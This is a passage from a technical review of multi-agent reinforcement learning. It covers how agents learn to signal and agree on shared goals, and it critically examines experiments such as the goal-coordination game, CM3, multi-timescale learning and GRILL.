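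Both agents succeed in these episodes even though they interpret the message differently. *Successful Misunderstandings* (2025) points out that most studies of learned communication don't check whether agents interpret messages the same way if the agents coordinate successfully. Nisioti and colleagues checked this by comparing the tables. Otherwise, they could have mistaken the high rewards for a sign of perfect agreement.

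The mismatch might also spread to goals the agents would do better to share. The follower in the example learns to connect message 0 with landmarks 1 and 3, and since it uses the same table for sending, it may send message 0 when it leads with that goal. Its partner connects message 0 with landmark 3 alone and goes there. The leader gets its full reward of 1, but the partner gets only 1/4, although it would have earned 1 by adopting the leader's goal. With an entry near 1/4, the partner tries the leader's goal in response to message 0 only about once in 1,800 times. This follows from the rules, though Nisioti and colleagues don't report it, and it could partly explain why alignment fell.

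### Agreement as a means to reward

The risky follower's behavior shows that the agents learned whatever earned reward, rather than agreement for its own sake. Sharing a goal earned reward when the leader's goal was cooperative. When Nisioti and colleagues removed the individual goals, they eliminated both the safe choice and the risky one. Alignment in training rose to 100%, and the pairs performed as well as those under central goal selection in both worlds.

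Sharing a cooperative goal is easy to learn in this world partly because every cooperative goal gives both agents the same reward, so a follower has no reason to prefer a different one from the leader's. The follower might do equally well with an overlapping goal, for example by choosing landmarks 1 and 3 if it has learned that a leader with landmarks 1 and 2 always goes to landmark 1. But the leader would then fail, its entry for the message would fall, and it would start trying other messages, which favours the goal that suits both agents.

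Agents with real preferences could have more trouble. Lee, Abate and Wooldridge (2025), in *Multi-agent coordination via communication partitions*, note that talking before a game helps self-interested players when one outcome is best for everyone, but can end in deadlock when there are several outcomes that nobody can improve on without making someone else worse off. This deadlock is a disagreement over what to do, unlike the one with 21 messages, which came from a faulty code. The goal-coordination game avoids such disputes by choosing at random whose goal counts. An agent that wanted to practise a particular goal, perhaps because it was making progress on it, would have to give that up whenever it was the follower.

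Inria's summary of the project slightly overstates the role of communication when it describes it as the mechanism that makes "independent goal selection" compatible with cooperation, because only the leader selects its goal independently in any one episode. The game divides the choice fairly between the agents over time, which is an improvement over an outside selector, but it doesn't reconcile goals that two agents have chosen separately.

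Nisioti and colleagues acknowledge that whether the risky follower is a fault depends on what the agents are for. It raises the total reward without harming the leader. But someone who needed two robots to work on exactly the same job would have to reward them for that directly or leave out the individual goals.

### New partners, new goals and larger groups

Cope and McBurney explain why learned codes usually fail between agents that trained separately. The messages have no meaning before training, so swapping which message means what in a successful code would produce another that works equally well, and each training run ends up with its own code.

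For the six-landmark world, it's possible to work out how badly this would go. Suppose two agents from different runs each have a perfect code with 21 of the 30 messages in use. The chance that the follower's code gives the leader's message the right meaning is 1 in 30. In another 9 out of 30 cases, the message has no meaning for the follower, which then chooses at random and is right 1 time in 21. Altogether,

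$$\frac{1}{30} + \frac{9}{30} \times \frac{1}{21} = \frac{1}{21},$$

which is exactly the chance of a match between independent agents. The strangers might also have learned incompatible divisions of labour, so that even a lucky match could fail. They could relearn the code if they kept training together, but an entry near 1 needs about 22 failing batches to fall to 0.1.

Cope and McBurney propose a way to avoid relearning by trial and error. A newcomer first develops its own code in practice games with other learners. It then studies recorded conversations from the group it will join and learns to translate between the two codes. In their experiments, this method needed less recorded communication than training the newcomer to imitate the group directly.

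In principle, the game is easy to extend to a population. The program would draw a different pair of agents for each episode, as in the Naming Game, and Nisioti and colleagues mention this possibility. Steels's results are encouraging for the vocabulary. His groups of 20 agents agreed on their words and kept them when one new agent joined every 1,000 games. With one new agent every 100 games, success fell to about 70%. Agents using the same kind of table could also learn new meanings, as long as these were added slowly. But all his agents learned the right meaning after a failure. Agents with only their own rewards to learn from would need many more rounds, and in a population each agent would also have to adapt its driving to every partner.

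Goals that need three or more agents at once would require a different game, because one leader would have to recruit several followers. The followers would also have to coordinate with one another, and they could not tell from a shared message which landmark each should take.

The table also can't represent goals that vary continuously, such as "stop 1.3 metres from the wall", because it needs a separate row for every goal and a separate column for every message. Nisioti and colleagues suggest replacing the table with a learned function that scores any combination of goal and message. The agents also start with a complete list of goals. Agents that invented their own would have to add a row for each new goal, and might not invent the same goals as each other.

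No one appears to have published an independent replication of the goal-coordination game, or a version with more than two agents. According to Inria's summary of work up to 2025, extending the principle to large populations and richer sets of goals "remains open". The evidence therefore comes from a single research group, which tested the game in one simulated room at two sizes.

In *From Grunts to Lexicons* (2025), two agents must pick up an item at the same moment, but each observes only part of what they need to know, such as the score of one of two items. The paper also studies larger groups, in which either every agent is connected to every other or the agents form a ring. As in the landmarks world, the agents learn to signal in order to act together. But they share the same task from the start, so their messages are about what they have observed, not which goal to pursue.

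## Experiments that separate learning to align from learning to solve

Pairs that play the goal-coordination game start more slowly than pairs that get matching goals from outside. They have to learn a code for goals as well as the skills to achieve them, and each kind of learning might delay the other. Whether it does depends on what the two kinds of learning have to share, which could be network parameters, training episodes, informative rewards or a predictable partner.

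### What the two kinds of learning share

Competition for parameters is the easiest to rule out. In the goal-coordination game, the code is stored in a table and the driving skill in a neural network, so an update to one can't overwrite the other. When a single network produces both messages and actions, the two can correlate without any signalling. In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (2019), agents' messages correlated with their actions even when the experimenters scrambled every message before it arrived. The correlation disappeared when messages and actions had completely separate networks, so it came from the shared parameters.

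Agents can still learn when they use the same parameters to act and communicate. *From Grunts to Grammar* (Piriyajitakonkij, Pan and colleagues, 2025) used independent PPO to train the foraging agents mentioned at the end of the previous section. Each agent uses one memory network to choose both actions and messages, and the pairs succeed more than 95% of the time.

Training episodes are a more plausible source of competition. In the goal-coordination game, many episodes have clashing goals while the code is poor, and these episodes give the policies little useful practice. The competition is indirect, because every batch updates both the tables and the policies.

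Both kinds of learning also depend on the same reward. When the agents fail, each one lowers its estimate for the message and adjusts its moves, even if only one of the two caused the failure. Meanwhile, its partner is changing both its code and its driving, so what worked in one batch may fail in the next.

### Why signals and skills have to wait for each other

Nisioti and colleagues also describe the chicken-and-egg problem. Agents get no reward for correct messages until they have the skills to achieve their goals, and they get little practice at those skills until the messages work.

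A follower that adopts the leader's goal earns about $ms$, as estimated earlier, where $m$ is how often messages are right and $s$ is how often the pair achieves its shared goals. If the pair achieves 10% of its shared goals, raising $m$ by 10 percentage points adds only 0.01 to the expected reward. If the pair achieves 80%, the same increase adds 0.08, which is much easier to detect. Likewise, a gain in skill adds little while most messages are wrong.

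In the landmarks world, agents can escape this circle because they can begin learning the skills without the code. An agent can practise driving with individual goals, and even independent agents learn to achieve most cooperative goals without any messages. Agents still need some skill before the code helps them earn rewards.

Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues (2019), in *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, studied tasks in which agents often failed to learn to communicate. In one task, a speaker and a listener each see an image of a different digit. The speaker sends one of 20 messages, and the listener must name the sum of the two digits. Both get a reward of 1 if the answer is right. A listener that ignores the messages can be right 10% of the time, and all 50 ordinary training runs ended at that level. While the speaker's messages are nearly random,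 the listener does best to ignore them, so the speaker has no reason to make them informative.

The researchers broke the deadlock with two extra terms in the training objective. One encourages the speaker to send different messages in different situations. It is based on the mutual information between the message $M$ and what the speaker has experienced, $X$:

$$I(M;X)=H(M)-H(M\mid X).$$

Here $H(M)$ measures how varied the messages are, and $H(M\mid X)$ measures how unpredictable they remain once $X$ is known. The other term encourages the listener to respond differently to different messages. Each term makes it worthwhile for the other agent to start using the messages, although neither rewards a correct code.

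The second task was Treasure Hunt, in which treasure is hidden in one of four tunnels. One agent can find the treasure but can't reach it, while the other can reach it but finds it only by a slow search. The table shows in how many of the 50 runs in each condition the agents learned to communicate usefully.

| Extra training terms | Adding digits | Treasure Hunt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 28% |
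| For the listener | 88% | 64% |
| For the speaker | 98% | 84% |
| For both | 100% | 94% |

Eccles and colleagues also tracked how much each agent could gain from the messages. When only the listener had an extra term, the speaker's possible gain rose first and the listener's followed. When only the speaker had one, the order was reversed. In Treasure Hunt, successful runs without extra terms reached an average reward of 14.7, close to the 15.4 of successful runs with both. The main difficulty was therefore starting to communicate. Even with both terms, many pairs learned only a limited code, such as one that reported on a single tunnel.

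The goal-coordination game has no such terms, but its rules have some of the same effects. The leader always has to send a message, and a lucky success soon makes it prefer one message for a goal. The follower has a separate column for each message, so it can easily learn to respond differently to each. *Mind model seems necessary for the emergence of communication*, an earlier theoretical analysis, predicts that two learners will conclude that communication is useless before chance gives them shared meanings. The game's rules help prevent this by making the leader keep sending messages, though a follower could still learn to answer all of them with the same goal.

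Long tasks make the problem harder. In *Emergence of Communication in an Interactive World with Consistent Speakers* (2018), a standard policy-gradient method failed when agents had to learn to communicate while learning long sequences of actions. The paper attributes this failure to both agents constantly changing, their early actions being random, and the tasks taking many steps. *Over-communicate no more* (2022) reports that agents learned a code more easily when they could send messages during a task than when they had to send them all beforehand, possibly because they could act on each message immediately.

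In the goal-coordination game, the follower receives messages before the episode and immediately uses them to choose a goal. Its policy then takes that goal as input at every step, so the follower doesn't have to remember the messages for up to 500 steps. GRILL, covered in the next section, also separates choosing a goal from acting to achieve it.

### The scaling comparison

Nisioti and colleagues tested which kind of learning takes longer as the world grows. They compared the goal-coordination game with central goal selection, where agents only have to learn the skills. Both groups trained on cooperative goals alone, once with three landmarks and once with six. With six landmarks, both took about four times as long to converge. The researchers conclude that the extra time comes from having more skills to learn, not from having more goals to align.

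Equal slowdowns don't establish this. The times in the table are invented. Central goal selection takes 1 unit in the small world, and aligning goals adds half a unit.

| | Three landmarks | Six landmarks | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central goal selection | 1 | 4 | 4 times |
| Game, if aligning takes the same time in both worlds | 1.5 | 4.5 | 3 times |
| Game, if aligning also takes four times as long | 1.5 | 6 | 4 times |

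If only the skills took longer to learn, the game should slow down by a smaller factor than central goal selection. Equal slowdowns mean either that the time for aligning goals grows just as fast, or that it is too short to notice in both worlds. The published comparison gives only curves and the phrase "about four times", which may be too imprecise to distinguish a threefold slowdown from a fourfold one.

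The study attributes the slowdown to an increase from 6 goals to 21, but those totals include individual goals, which this experiment left out. The agents had 3 cooperative goals in the small world and 15 in the large one. Training time therefore grew by a smaller factor than the number of goals, probably because the goals share skills. With six landmarks, for example, driving to landmark 1 is part of five different cooperative goals.

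The two worlds also differ in more than their landmarks. The larger one has twice the time limit, and its batches contain 60,000 steps instead of 16,500. Assuming that "four times" refers to steps, the slowdown looks quite different in other units:

| Unit of training | Increase from three to six landmarks |
|---|---|
| Steps | About 4 times |
| Episodes, if all run to their time limit | About 2 times |
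| Batches | About 1.1 times |
| Episodes per cooperative goal | About 0.4 times |

The agents update their message tables once per batch, so they needed hardly more updates to align 15 goals than to align 3, though each update drew on more episodes. This supports the view that aligning goals is not the main burden in training with 3 to 15 goals.

Larger worlds could be different, and two sizes are too few to show a trend. Catteeuw and Manderick estimate that their signalling rule needs about $N^3$ rounds for $N$ states, which gives 27 rounds for 3 goals and 3,375 for 15 goals, 125 times as many. Yet 3,375 rounds would be only 0.4% of the 852,000 or more episodes in a run of 426 million steps, the length that Nisioti and colleagues state. Even in a run of 42.6 million steps, which would fit their plots better, they would be only 4%. The time needed to align goals could therefore be growing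 very fast without showing up in the results. With 24 landmarks, there would be 276 cooperative goals and the estimate would be 21 million rounds. The agents in the landmarks world use a different rule, so these figures are only an illustration.

Central goal selection measures how long agents take to learn skills when their goals are already aligned. The missing comparison is how long they take to align goals when they already have the skills. To measure this, an experimenter could train pairs on matching goals, freeze their policies, and then let them learn only the message tables. Repeating this with different numbers of landmarks would show how the alignment time grows.

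### Why more goals can make learning faster

In a second comparison, Nisioti and colleagues kept six landmarks and varied the mix of goals. With both the goal-coordination game and central goal selection, pairs that trained on all 21 goals converged faster than pairs that trained only on the 15 cooperative ones. The researchers explain that agents master the individual goals quickly and then use what they have learned for the cooperative ones.

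If the tests used the same mix of goals as the training, part of this speedup comes from easier tests. A pair that has mastered only the individual goals would pass some of the tests in the mixed condition but none in the other condition. Curves for the cooperative goals alone would show how much the individual goals help.

The explanation is still plausible, because practice at individual goals doesn't depend on partners or messages. Nobody has to schedule this practice, because the agents master the easy goals first even though they draw all goals at random throughout training.

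### Learning at different speeds

A designer can also make one kind of learning slower than the other. Nisioti and colleagues chose small updates for the message tables so that the policies have time to adapt. Even with small updates, a message can become the usual choice for a goal after three or four rewarded batches, as calculated earlier. A run has 7,100 batches at the stated length of 426 million steps, or 710 if it lasts only 42.6 million. The code can therefore settle while the agents are still poor drivers. Nisioti and colleagues report results for only one update rate, so it is unclear whether slower updates would produce better codes or just delay them.

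Nekoei, Badrinaaraayanan and colleagues (2023), in *Dealing With Non-stationarity in Decentralized Cooperative Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, varied the speed between agents instead. They begin with an example in which simultaneous learning fails. Three agents try to estimate a number $x$, which is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Agent $i$ sees $y_i$, which is $x$ plus noise with variance 0.5, and guesses $K_i y_i$. The team wants the average of the three guesses to be as close to $x$ as possible. Working out the best multiplier for agent $i$, given what the others do, gives

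$$K_i = 2-\frac{2}{3}\sum_{j\neq i}K_j.$$

Suppose all three multipliers start at 0. Each agent then finds that 2 would be best for it. If all three switch to 2, the average guess is much too large, so they all overcorrect in the other direction. If they take turns, each can take account of what the others have just done:

| Round | All agents change at once | Agents take turns |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
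| 1 | 2, 2, 2 | 2, 0.67, 0.22 |
| 2 | −0.67, −0.67, −0.67 | 1.41, 0.91, 0.45 |
| 3 | 2.89, 2.89, 2.89 | 1.09, 0.97, 0.63 |
| 4 | −1.85, −1.85, −1.85 | 0.93, 0.96, 0.74 |

The best value for all three is 6/7, or about 0.86. Agents approach it when they take turns changing, but swing further and further away when they all change at the same time. Real agents adjust their policies in small steps, which makes such swings less likely.

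Nekoei and colleagues prove that the team's performance always settles when agents take turns and each finds its best response, because no turn can lower the shared reward and the reward can't rise forever. But the agents may settle where none can do better by changing alone, even though they could do better by changing together. The flawed signalling codes described earlier are examples of this, so taking turns would not repair them. The proof also relies on a shared reward, whereas in the landmarks world an agent that improves its own return might lower its partner's.

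Taking turns is slow because only one agent learns at a time. Nekoei and colleagues therefore use what they call multi-timescale learning, in which one agent learns quickly while the others learn slowly, and the fast agent changes regularly. This is the same as independent learning if all agents learn at the same speed, and the same as taking turns if the slow agents don't learn at all.

The experiments used 12 tasks with 2 to 10 agents. Scores range from 0 to 1, where 1 is the best result any method achieved on a given task.

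| Method | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| Independent PPO | 0.534 | 0.578 |
| Multi-timescale PPO | 0.599 | 0.714 |
| Independent Q-learning | 0.363 | 0.464 |
| Multi-timescale Q-learning | 0.404 | 0.507 |

Multi-timescale PPO closed 16% to 58% of the gap between independent PPO and the best comparable method with centralised training, depending on the group of tasks. Some of the largest gains came in Speaker-Listener, where one agent has to tell another where to go. This suggests that a steadier partner helps agents that are learning to signal.

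Part of the improvement may come from more tuning, since the new method has two learning rates and a switching period to choose, while independent learning has only one rate. When Nekoei and colleagues gave both versions of Q-learning 50 trials each, the multi-timescale version did better on 7 of 10 tasks. The agents also have to agree on the schedule beforehand, which requires a small amount of central planning.

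Keeping a partner fixed makes it predictable but also leaves its weaknesses in place, which can do harm if the partner still has a lot to learn. *Multi-Agent Deep Research* (2025) trains a team of language models in which a main agent works with a sub-agent. On three benchmarks, training both agents gave consistently better results than training the main agent with a fixed sub-agent.

### Practising alone first

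Yang and colleagues divided training into two stages in CM3, which they first posted in 2018 and published in 2020. In the first stage, an agent learns alone to reach any of its possible goals. In the second, copies of the trained agent share a world and continue to learn, each with an added network module that processes what it observes about the others.

The idea is that agents have to be able to pursue their own goals before they run into situations where they need to cooperate. Yang and colleagues give the example of two agents that start at opposite ends of a corridor three squares wide and have to swap places. Each needs to step aside, walk three squares forward and step back. Agents that move at random rarely do this. Now suppose that each agent has learned to head for its target and moves at random only half of the time. Eight of the ten moves then have a probability of 0.625 instead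 of 0.25, while the two sidesteps have a probability of 0.125 instead of 0.25. The pair is therefore

$$\left(\frac{0.625}{0.25}\right)^8\left(\frac{0.125}{0.25}\right)^2\approx 380$$

times as likely to discover the manoeuvre.

In the second stage, an agent also has to learn how its actions affect the others. CM3 estimates this with a credit function,

$$Q_n(s,a^m)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t R_t^n \;\middle|\; s_0=s,\ a_0^m=a^m\right],$$

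which gives the return that agent $n$ can expect if agent $m$ takes action $a^m$ in state $s$. For example, it can estimate how one car's lane change affects another car's chances of reaching its own lane. To update agent $m$, the algorithm calculates for each agent $n$

$$A_{n,m}=Q_n(s,\mathbf{a})-\sum_{\hat a}\pi^m(\hat a\mid o^m,g^m)\,Q_n(s,\hat a).$$

The first term is agent $n$'s expected return given all agents' actions. The second is its expected return averaged over agent $m$'s possible actions. The algorithm sums the difference between the two terms over all agents $n$, so agent $m$ learns to help others as well as itself.

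Yang and colleagues tested CM3 with three runs per method on three kinds of task:

| Task | Solo episodes in the first stage | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Moving to assigned targets without colliding | 1,000 | Converged over 15,000 episodes sooner than independent learners, with the same final performance |
| Changing lanes in traffic | 2,500 | Learned to merge, as did QMIX, a method with centralised training; independent learners kept driving straight |
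| Checkers, a game of collecting coloured squares | 5,000 | Reached the best possible score, 24, about 10,000 episodes sooner than two methods with centralised training |

The second stage took 80,000 training episodes in the first task and 50,000 in the others, so the solo stage added little training. In the driving task, Yang and colleagues also tested the cars in heavy traffic after training them in pairs on an empty road. Pairs trained with CM3 earned 14.9 to 16.4 points out of 20 in four kinds of lane change, compared with 9.7 to 14.3 for independent learners.

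Yang and colleagues removed parts of CM3 one at a time to find out which mattered. Without the solo stage, agents learned more slowly and less reliably. Without the credit function, they soon learned to reach their own goals but often collided and couldn't maintain a cooperative solution. The paper reports both results only as curves, without final scores.

The effect of the solo stage is hard to measure because the groups also explored differently. In the first task, agents in CM3's second stage went from 50% random moves to 5% over 20,000 episodes. Agents without a solo stage, like the independent learners, went from 100% to 5% over 80,000 episodes, so they still made 76% of their moves at random after 20,000. Some of the difference in learning speed may therefore come from the exploration schedule rather than from solo practice, although inexperienced agents do need to explore more, and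 Yang and colleagues tuned these settings.

With perfect estimates, the credit function's average over agent $m$'s actions equals the ordinary value estimate that replaced it in the comparison, so both versions would update the policies in the same way. The credit function's benefit must therefore come from how the networks learn their estimates.

CM3 separates learning to act alone from learning to cooperate. An outside process assigns the agents goals that can all be achieved together, so the experiments don't separate learning to align goals from learning to achieve them. The agents also use centralised training and learn to raise the total reward. CM3's evidence that solo skills make joint solutions easier to find still applies to the landmarks world.

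*Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses similar stages. Its drones first learn to race while their opponents are invisible and can't collide with them. Later, the opponents become visible and solid. This is evidence that staging helps agents learn around other agents, but because the drones compete, it doesn't show whether staging helps agents learn to share goals.

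### Mixing solo and joint practice

Solo practice can be mixed with joint practice throughout training instead of coming first, as in *Emergence of Collective Open-Ended Exploration from Decentralized Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Bornemann, Nisioti and colleagues, 2023). Two agents had to complete three subtasks in a row, such as combining objects or carrying the right object to a machine, and had to discover by trial and error what the subtasks were. A single agent could do every subtask, but two could be faster. Some pairs trained only in joint episodes, while the agents in other pairs spent half of their episodes alone in separate worlds.

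Pairs with mixed training did better even when working together, although they had only half as many joint episodes. They solved over 70% of the task sequences from training. Pairs that had trained only together failed the third subtask in most episodes, usually because they ran out of time. In these pairs, one agent also tended to be much less skilled than the other.

Bornemann and colleagues attribute this to the shared reward. If one agent completes a subtask while the other wanders, both get the reward, and the second agent learns to keep wandering. In a solo episode, an agent gets a reward only for its own work. Agents in the landmarks world have separate rewards, which reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it, because an agent whose goal is landmark 1 also gets its reward when its partner gets there first.

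The researchers then replaced some of the subtasks with ones that required both agents, such as activating two landmarks within ten steps of each other. Pairs with mixed training had never needed to cooperate before, yet they narrowly outperformed pairs that had trained only on sequences with such subtasks. These sequences can include subtasks that one agent can do alone, so better solo skills may explain part of the advantage. In another new task, one agent had to hold down a pressure plate while the other carried an object to a machine. The pairs solved it in 45% of trials. They often got stuck because both agents kept returning to the plate, until one left to explore.

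These agents acquired many of the skills for cooperation without practising goals that required it. But they always had the same task, so the experiment didn't test whether solo practice helps agents agree on a goal.

A designer can also save solo successes from joint episodes. In *Cooperative Multi-UAV Navigation in Complex Environments via Systematic Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), each drone has its own goal. If all the drones reach their goals, the program stores the episode in a shared memory of joint successes. If exactly one does, the program can store that drone's path in a separate memory for later training, so a drone can still learn to reach its own goal from a failed joint episode. The drones move on to harder scenarios only when they all succeed together often enough and rarely collide.

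### When staging can't help

Early practice can also harm later performance. *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) tested a curriculum for language models that emphasised games in which betraying the other player is the stable outcome. It lowered their later performance by 27.4%, apparently because it made them too pessimistic about cooperation. Letting the models exchange brief messages was much more effective, raising cooperation from 0% to 96.7% in the Stag Hunt, where two players do best by cooperating but each also has a safe option. The curriculum taught the models through lessons in their prompts, without changing their networks, so its effect may not carry over to the agents in the landmarks world.

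If agents played the goal-coordination game during a first stage with only individual goals, followers would learn to answer messages with single landmarks, and they would keep getting safe rewards for this after cooperative goals were introduced. Leaving the message tables unchanged until the second stage would be safer.

Solo practice doesn't help with a goal that a lone agent can't make any progress towards. In the landmarks world, driving to one landmark is half of a cooperative goal, so an agent can practise it alone if the designer adds individual goals that reward it. But if a table is too heavy for one robot, a lone robot that pushes correctly gets the same result as one that does nothing. The foraging game of Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues has the same problem, because both agents have to pick up an item at the same moment. Their agents learned it without a solo stage, but they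 had only a 5-by-5 grid to search and a single task that they always shared. In a larger world with many goals, agents would succeed together by chance much less often.

For such goals, a designer could start with easier joint tasks, such as a lighter table, or pair each learner with an agent that already has the skill. The designer could also impose matching goals at first and later let the agents match goals through their own messages, which would require a central coordinator for only part of the training. Even then, as calculated earlier, skilled followers would do better with safe individual goals while too many messages were wrong.

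An agent needs a partner to practise agreeing on goals, but that partner can be a copy of itself. Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues found this useful. Their pairs initially learned a different code for each direction, so an agent couldn't understand its own messages. Mixing in episodes with copies encouraged the agents to use a common code, while they also kept practising with each other. Two agents that practised only with their own copies would end up with incompatible codes, like the separately trained agents described earlier.

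## Experiments in which agents read or infer each other's goals

An agent could find out its partner's goal without a learned code, either by seeing a cue, such as a label on the partner, or by inferring the goal from how the partner moves. Making both goals visible didn't help in the landmarks world, but each agent there had to pursue the goal it had drawn. Knowing the partner's goal should be more useful to an agent that can change its own goal in response.

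Taylor-Davies, Bramley and Lucas built such an agent in *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals*. The paper is about ad hoc teamwork, in which the designer controls one agent that has to work with teammates it has never met. Research on ad hoc teamwork usually assumes that all teammates share the same goals. In this paper, each agent has its own set of rewarding goals, and the learning agent has to judge in every episode whether there is anything to cooperate on.

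### Which goals are worthwhile

Let $G_{\text{own}}$ be the set of goals that reward the learning agent, $G_{\text{team}}$ the goals that reward at least one teammate, and $G_{\text{solo}}$ the goals that one agent can achieve alone. The worthwhile goals are

$$G_{\text{worth}}=(G_{\text{own}}\cap G_{\text{team}})\cup(G_{\text{own}}\cap G_{\text{solo}}).$$

Suppose a small fruit takes one agent to pick and a large fruit takes two. The learning agent gets rewards for apples and oranges, and its teammate gets rewards for apples and plums. All apples and small oranges are then worthwhile for the learning agent. Large oranges are not, because the teammate has no reason to help pick them, and neither are plums, because they earn the learning agent nothing.

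Three cases can arise:

| Case | Condition | Example, if the teammate wants apples and plums |
|---|---|---|
| Full overlap | All of the agent's goals are in $G_{\text{team}}$ | The agent wants apples |
| Partial overlap | Some but not all of the agent's goals are in $G_{\text{team}}$ | The agent wants apples and oranges |
| No overlap | None of the agent's goals are in $G_{\text{team}}$ | The agent wants oranges |

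The formula only covers what is possible in principle, so a large apple counts as worthwhile even if the teammate is busy with plums. It also leaves out accidental help from a partner with a different goal, which can occur in the landmarks world. For goals that need three agents, it would count too many as worthwhile, because it requires only one teammate to share the goal.

### Imitation for actions, reinforcement for goals

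The method, GRILL, teaches agents how to achieve a goal and which goal to pursue in separate stages. It separates them because the best way to fetch an apple is the same for every agent that wants one, but whether to go for an apple depends on what the agent and its current teammate want.

The first stage uses 2 million recorded steps of agents that follow hand-written rules. The program cuts the records into pieces of fixed length, in each of which an agent pursues a single goal. One network, the encoder, gives each piece a label from a finite set. Two other networks use the label to make predictions. One predicts each action from the observation just before it, and the other predicts the last observation in the piece from the first. Training minimises

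$$\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_a+(1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_o,$$

where $\mathcal{L}_a$ is the error in the predicted actions, $\mathcal{L}_o$ is the error in the predicted last observation, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. The networks never receive the true goals. But a label can only improve both predictions if it carries information about where the agent was heading, so the labels come to stand for goals. The action predictor is then a goal-conditioned policy, and the program keeps it and discards the other two networks.

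In the second stage, PPO trains another policy to pick a label based on the current situation. The policy from the first stage turns that label into moves.

The learning agent also sees a cue about its teammate's goals. The cue contains a 1 for each goal that rewards the teammate and a 0 for each goal that doesn't, with random noise added to every number. The noise usually has a variance of 0.05, so a single number falls on the wrong side of 1/2 only about 1% of the time.

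Only one agent learns in these experiments. Its single teammate follows fixed rules, and the learner has all its action skills before it starts learning to choose goals. This avoids the chicken-and-egg problem of the goal-coordination game.

### Three ways of choosing badly

Taylor-Davies and colleagues tested GRILL in two grid worlds. In one, cooperative reaching, there is a reward tile in each corner and one in the centre. A corner tile gives a reward only if both agents go there, and that reward is 1 for some agents and 0 for others. The centre tile gives 0.2 to an agent that goes there alone. An agent can't leave a reward tile once it has reached one. A corner with a reward of 1 is therefore the better choice if the probability that the teammate will join is above 20%. A follower would face the same choice in the goal-coordination game with $\beta = 5$.

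The second world, level-based foraging, has three kinds of fruit. Each fruit and each agent has a level, and agents can pick a fruit only if their levels add up to at least the fruit's level. Both agents are at level 1, so picking any fruit above that level requires both of them.

The comparison included ordinary PPO and two methods, LIAM and OMG, that add a network to model the teammate. An "oracle" that knows everyone's goals and takes the shortest path served as a reference. Each method had 20 training runs per world, and each trained agent played 1,000 test episodes for each kind of overlap.

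In cooperative reaching, all methods came close to the oracle when goals overlapped fully or partly. They did much worse with no overlap, and GRILL did best in that case. In foraging, GRILL earned clearly more than the others in all three cases. The goals that the agents pursued show where the difference came from:

| Mistake | Cooperative reaching | Foraging |
|---|---|---|
| Pursuing a goal that doesn't reward the agent | No method did this | PPO, LIAM and OMG did; GRILL didn't |
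| Pursuing a cooperative goal that the teammate doesn't share | All did, and PPO chose the right tile less than 30% of the time when there was no overlap | PPO, LIAM and OMG did; GRILL hardly ever did |
| Neglecting a cooperative goal that the teammate shares | All did, to a similar extent | All did, and GRILL slightly more than the others |

In foraging, GRILL chose worthwhile goals more than 90% of the time. Its advantage came from avoiding useless and hopeless goals, not from cooperating more when cooperation was possible. The measure may exaggerate the baselines' mistakes, because it counts an agent as pursuing any fruit it tries to collect from a neighbouring square. An agent that tries every fruit it passes therefore appears to choose goals poorly, even if it loses little time.

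The experiments show GRILL's advantage more clearly than its cause. All methods had the same total number of steps, but 2 million of GRILL's steps came from demonstrations by agents that already knew how to reach their goals. The other methods had to learn this by exploring. GRILL's advantage may come partly from separating the choice of goals from the choice of actions, or it may come mostly from the demonstrations. Testing a PPO agent that first imitated the same demonstrations would help distinguish these explanations.

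### When it pays to model the teammate

A variant called GRILL-M has an extra network that learns to predict the teammate's actions. It passes its internal summary of the teammate to the policy that chooses goals. This made no visible difference in cooperative reaching. In foraging, the benefit depended on how well the agent could read its teammate's goals from the cue:

| Cue about the teammate's goals | Increase in average return from modelling the teammate |
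|---|---|
| Little noise (variance 0.05) | 5.5% |
| Much noise (variance 1) | 95.2% |
| No cue | 142.6% |

With a variance of 1, a single number in the cue falls on the wrong side of 1/2 about 31% of the time. One would expect the pattern if the teammate's behaviour reveals the same information as the cue, because watching the teammate would then add little when the cue is clear and a lot when it isn't.

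These percentages compare GRILL-M with plain GRILL under the same conditions. Plain GRILL presumably earns less as the cue gets worse, so a gain of 142.6% doesn't mean that GRILL-M does well without a cue. The extra network also has a memory, which GRILL's policies lack, so some of the gain may come from remembering what the teammate did earlier rather than from prediction.

### Asking what one would want oneself

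The network in GRILL-M predicts actions, so anything it learns about goals is implicit. In *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Raileanu, Denton and colleagues, 2018), agents estimate their partner's goal explicitly, in effect by finding which goal would have led them to act as the partner did.

Each agent's policy network takes in the state, the agent's own goal and its current guess at the partner's goal. To interpret a move by the partner, the agent runs the same network from the partner's position, with the two goals swapped. It then adjusts its guess, usually ten times per move, to make the observed move more probable. Suppose the agent would step left with probability 0.6 if its goal were A and 0.2 if its goal were B. If the partner steps left, that move is three times as likely under A, so the guess shifts towards A. This method needs no messages or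 second network, but the partner must behave much as the agent would.

Both agents learn in these experiments, unlike in GRILL. In the coin game, coins come in three colours, and each agent has one of them. Both agents receive the same reward, which rises with the square of the number of coins they collect in each of their own two colours and falls with the square of the number in the third. An agent that knows its partner's colour can therefore collect those coins too. Agents that inferred goals collected clearly more coins in the partner's colour than in the third colour. Other agents learned to predict the partner's next move. They were right about half of the time but collected coins in the partner's colour and the third colour equally often, so they had not gained useful knowledge of the partner's goal from their predictions.

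The door game is closer to the problem of agreeing on a goal. Two agents share a grid with five doors and five switches, and a door stays open only while an agent stands on its switch. Both agents earn a reward when either reaches its own goal behind a door. One agent therefore has to set its own goal aside, work out from the other's movements which door the other needs, and open it. These movements serve the same purpose as the leader's message in the goal-coordination game, with the advantage that they already have meaning for any agent that has learned to head for a door itself.

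Inferring goals is difficult in this game because an agent can interpret a partner walking to a door only after learning that role itself, and it also needs to learn the role of standing on the switch. Agents that inferred goals did only slightly better than the strongest baseline. They also took longer to identify the goal, which is a disadvantage when an episode lasts at most 22 steps.

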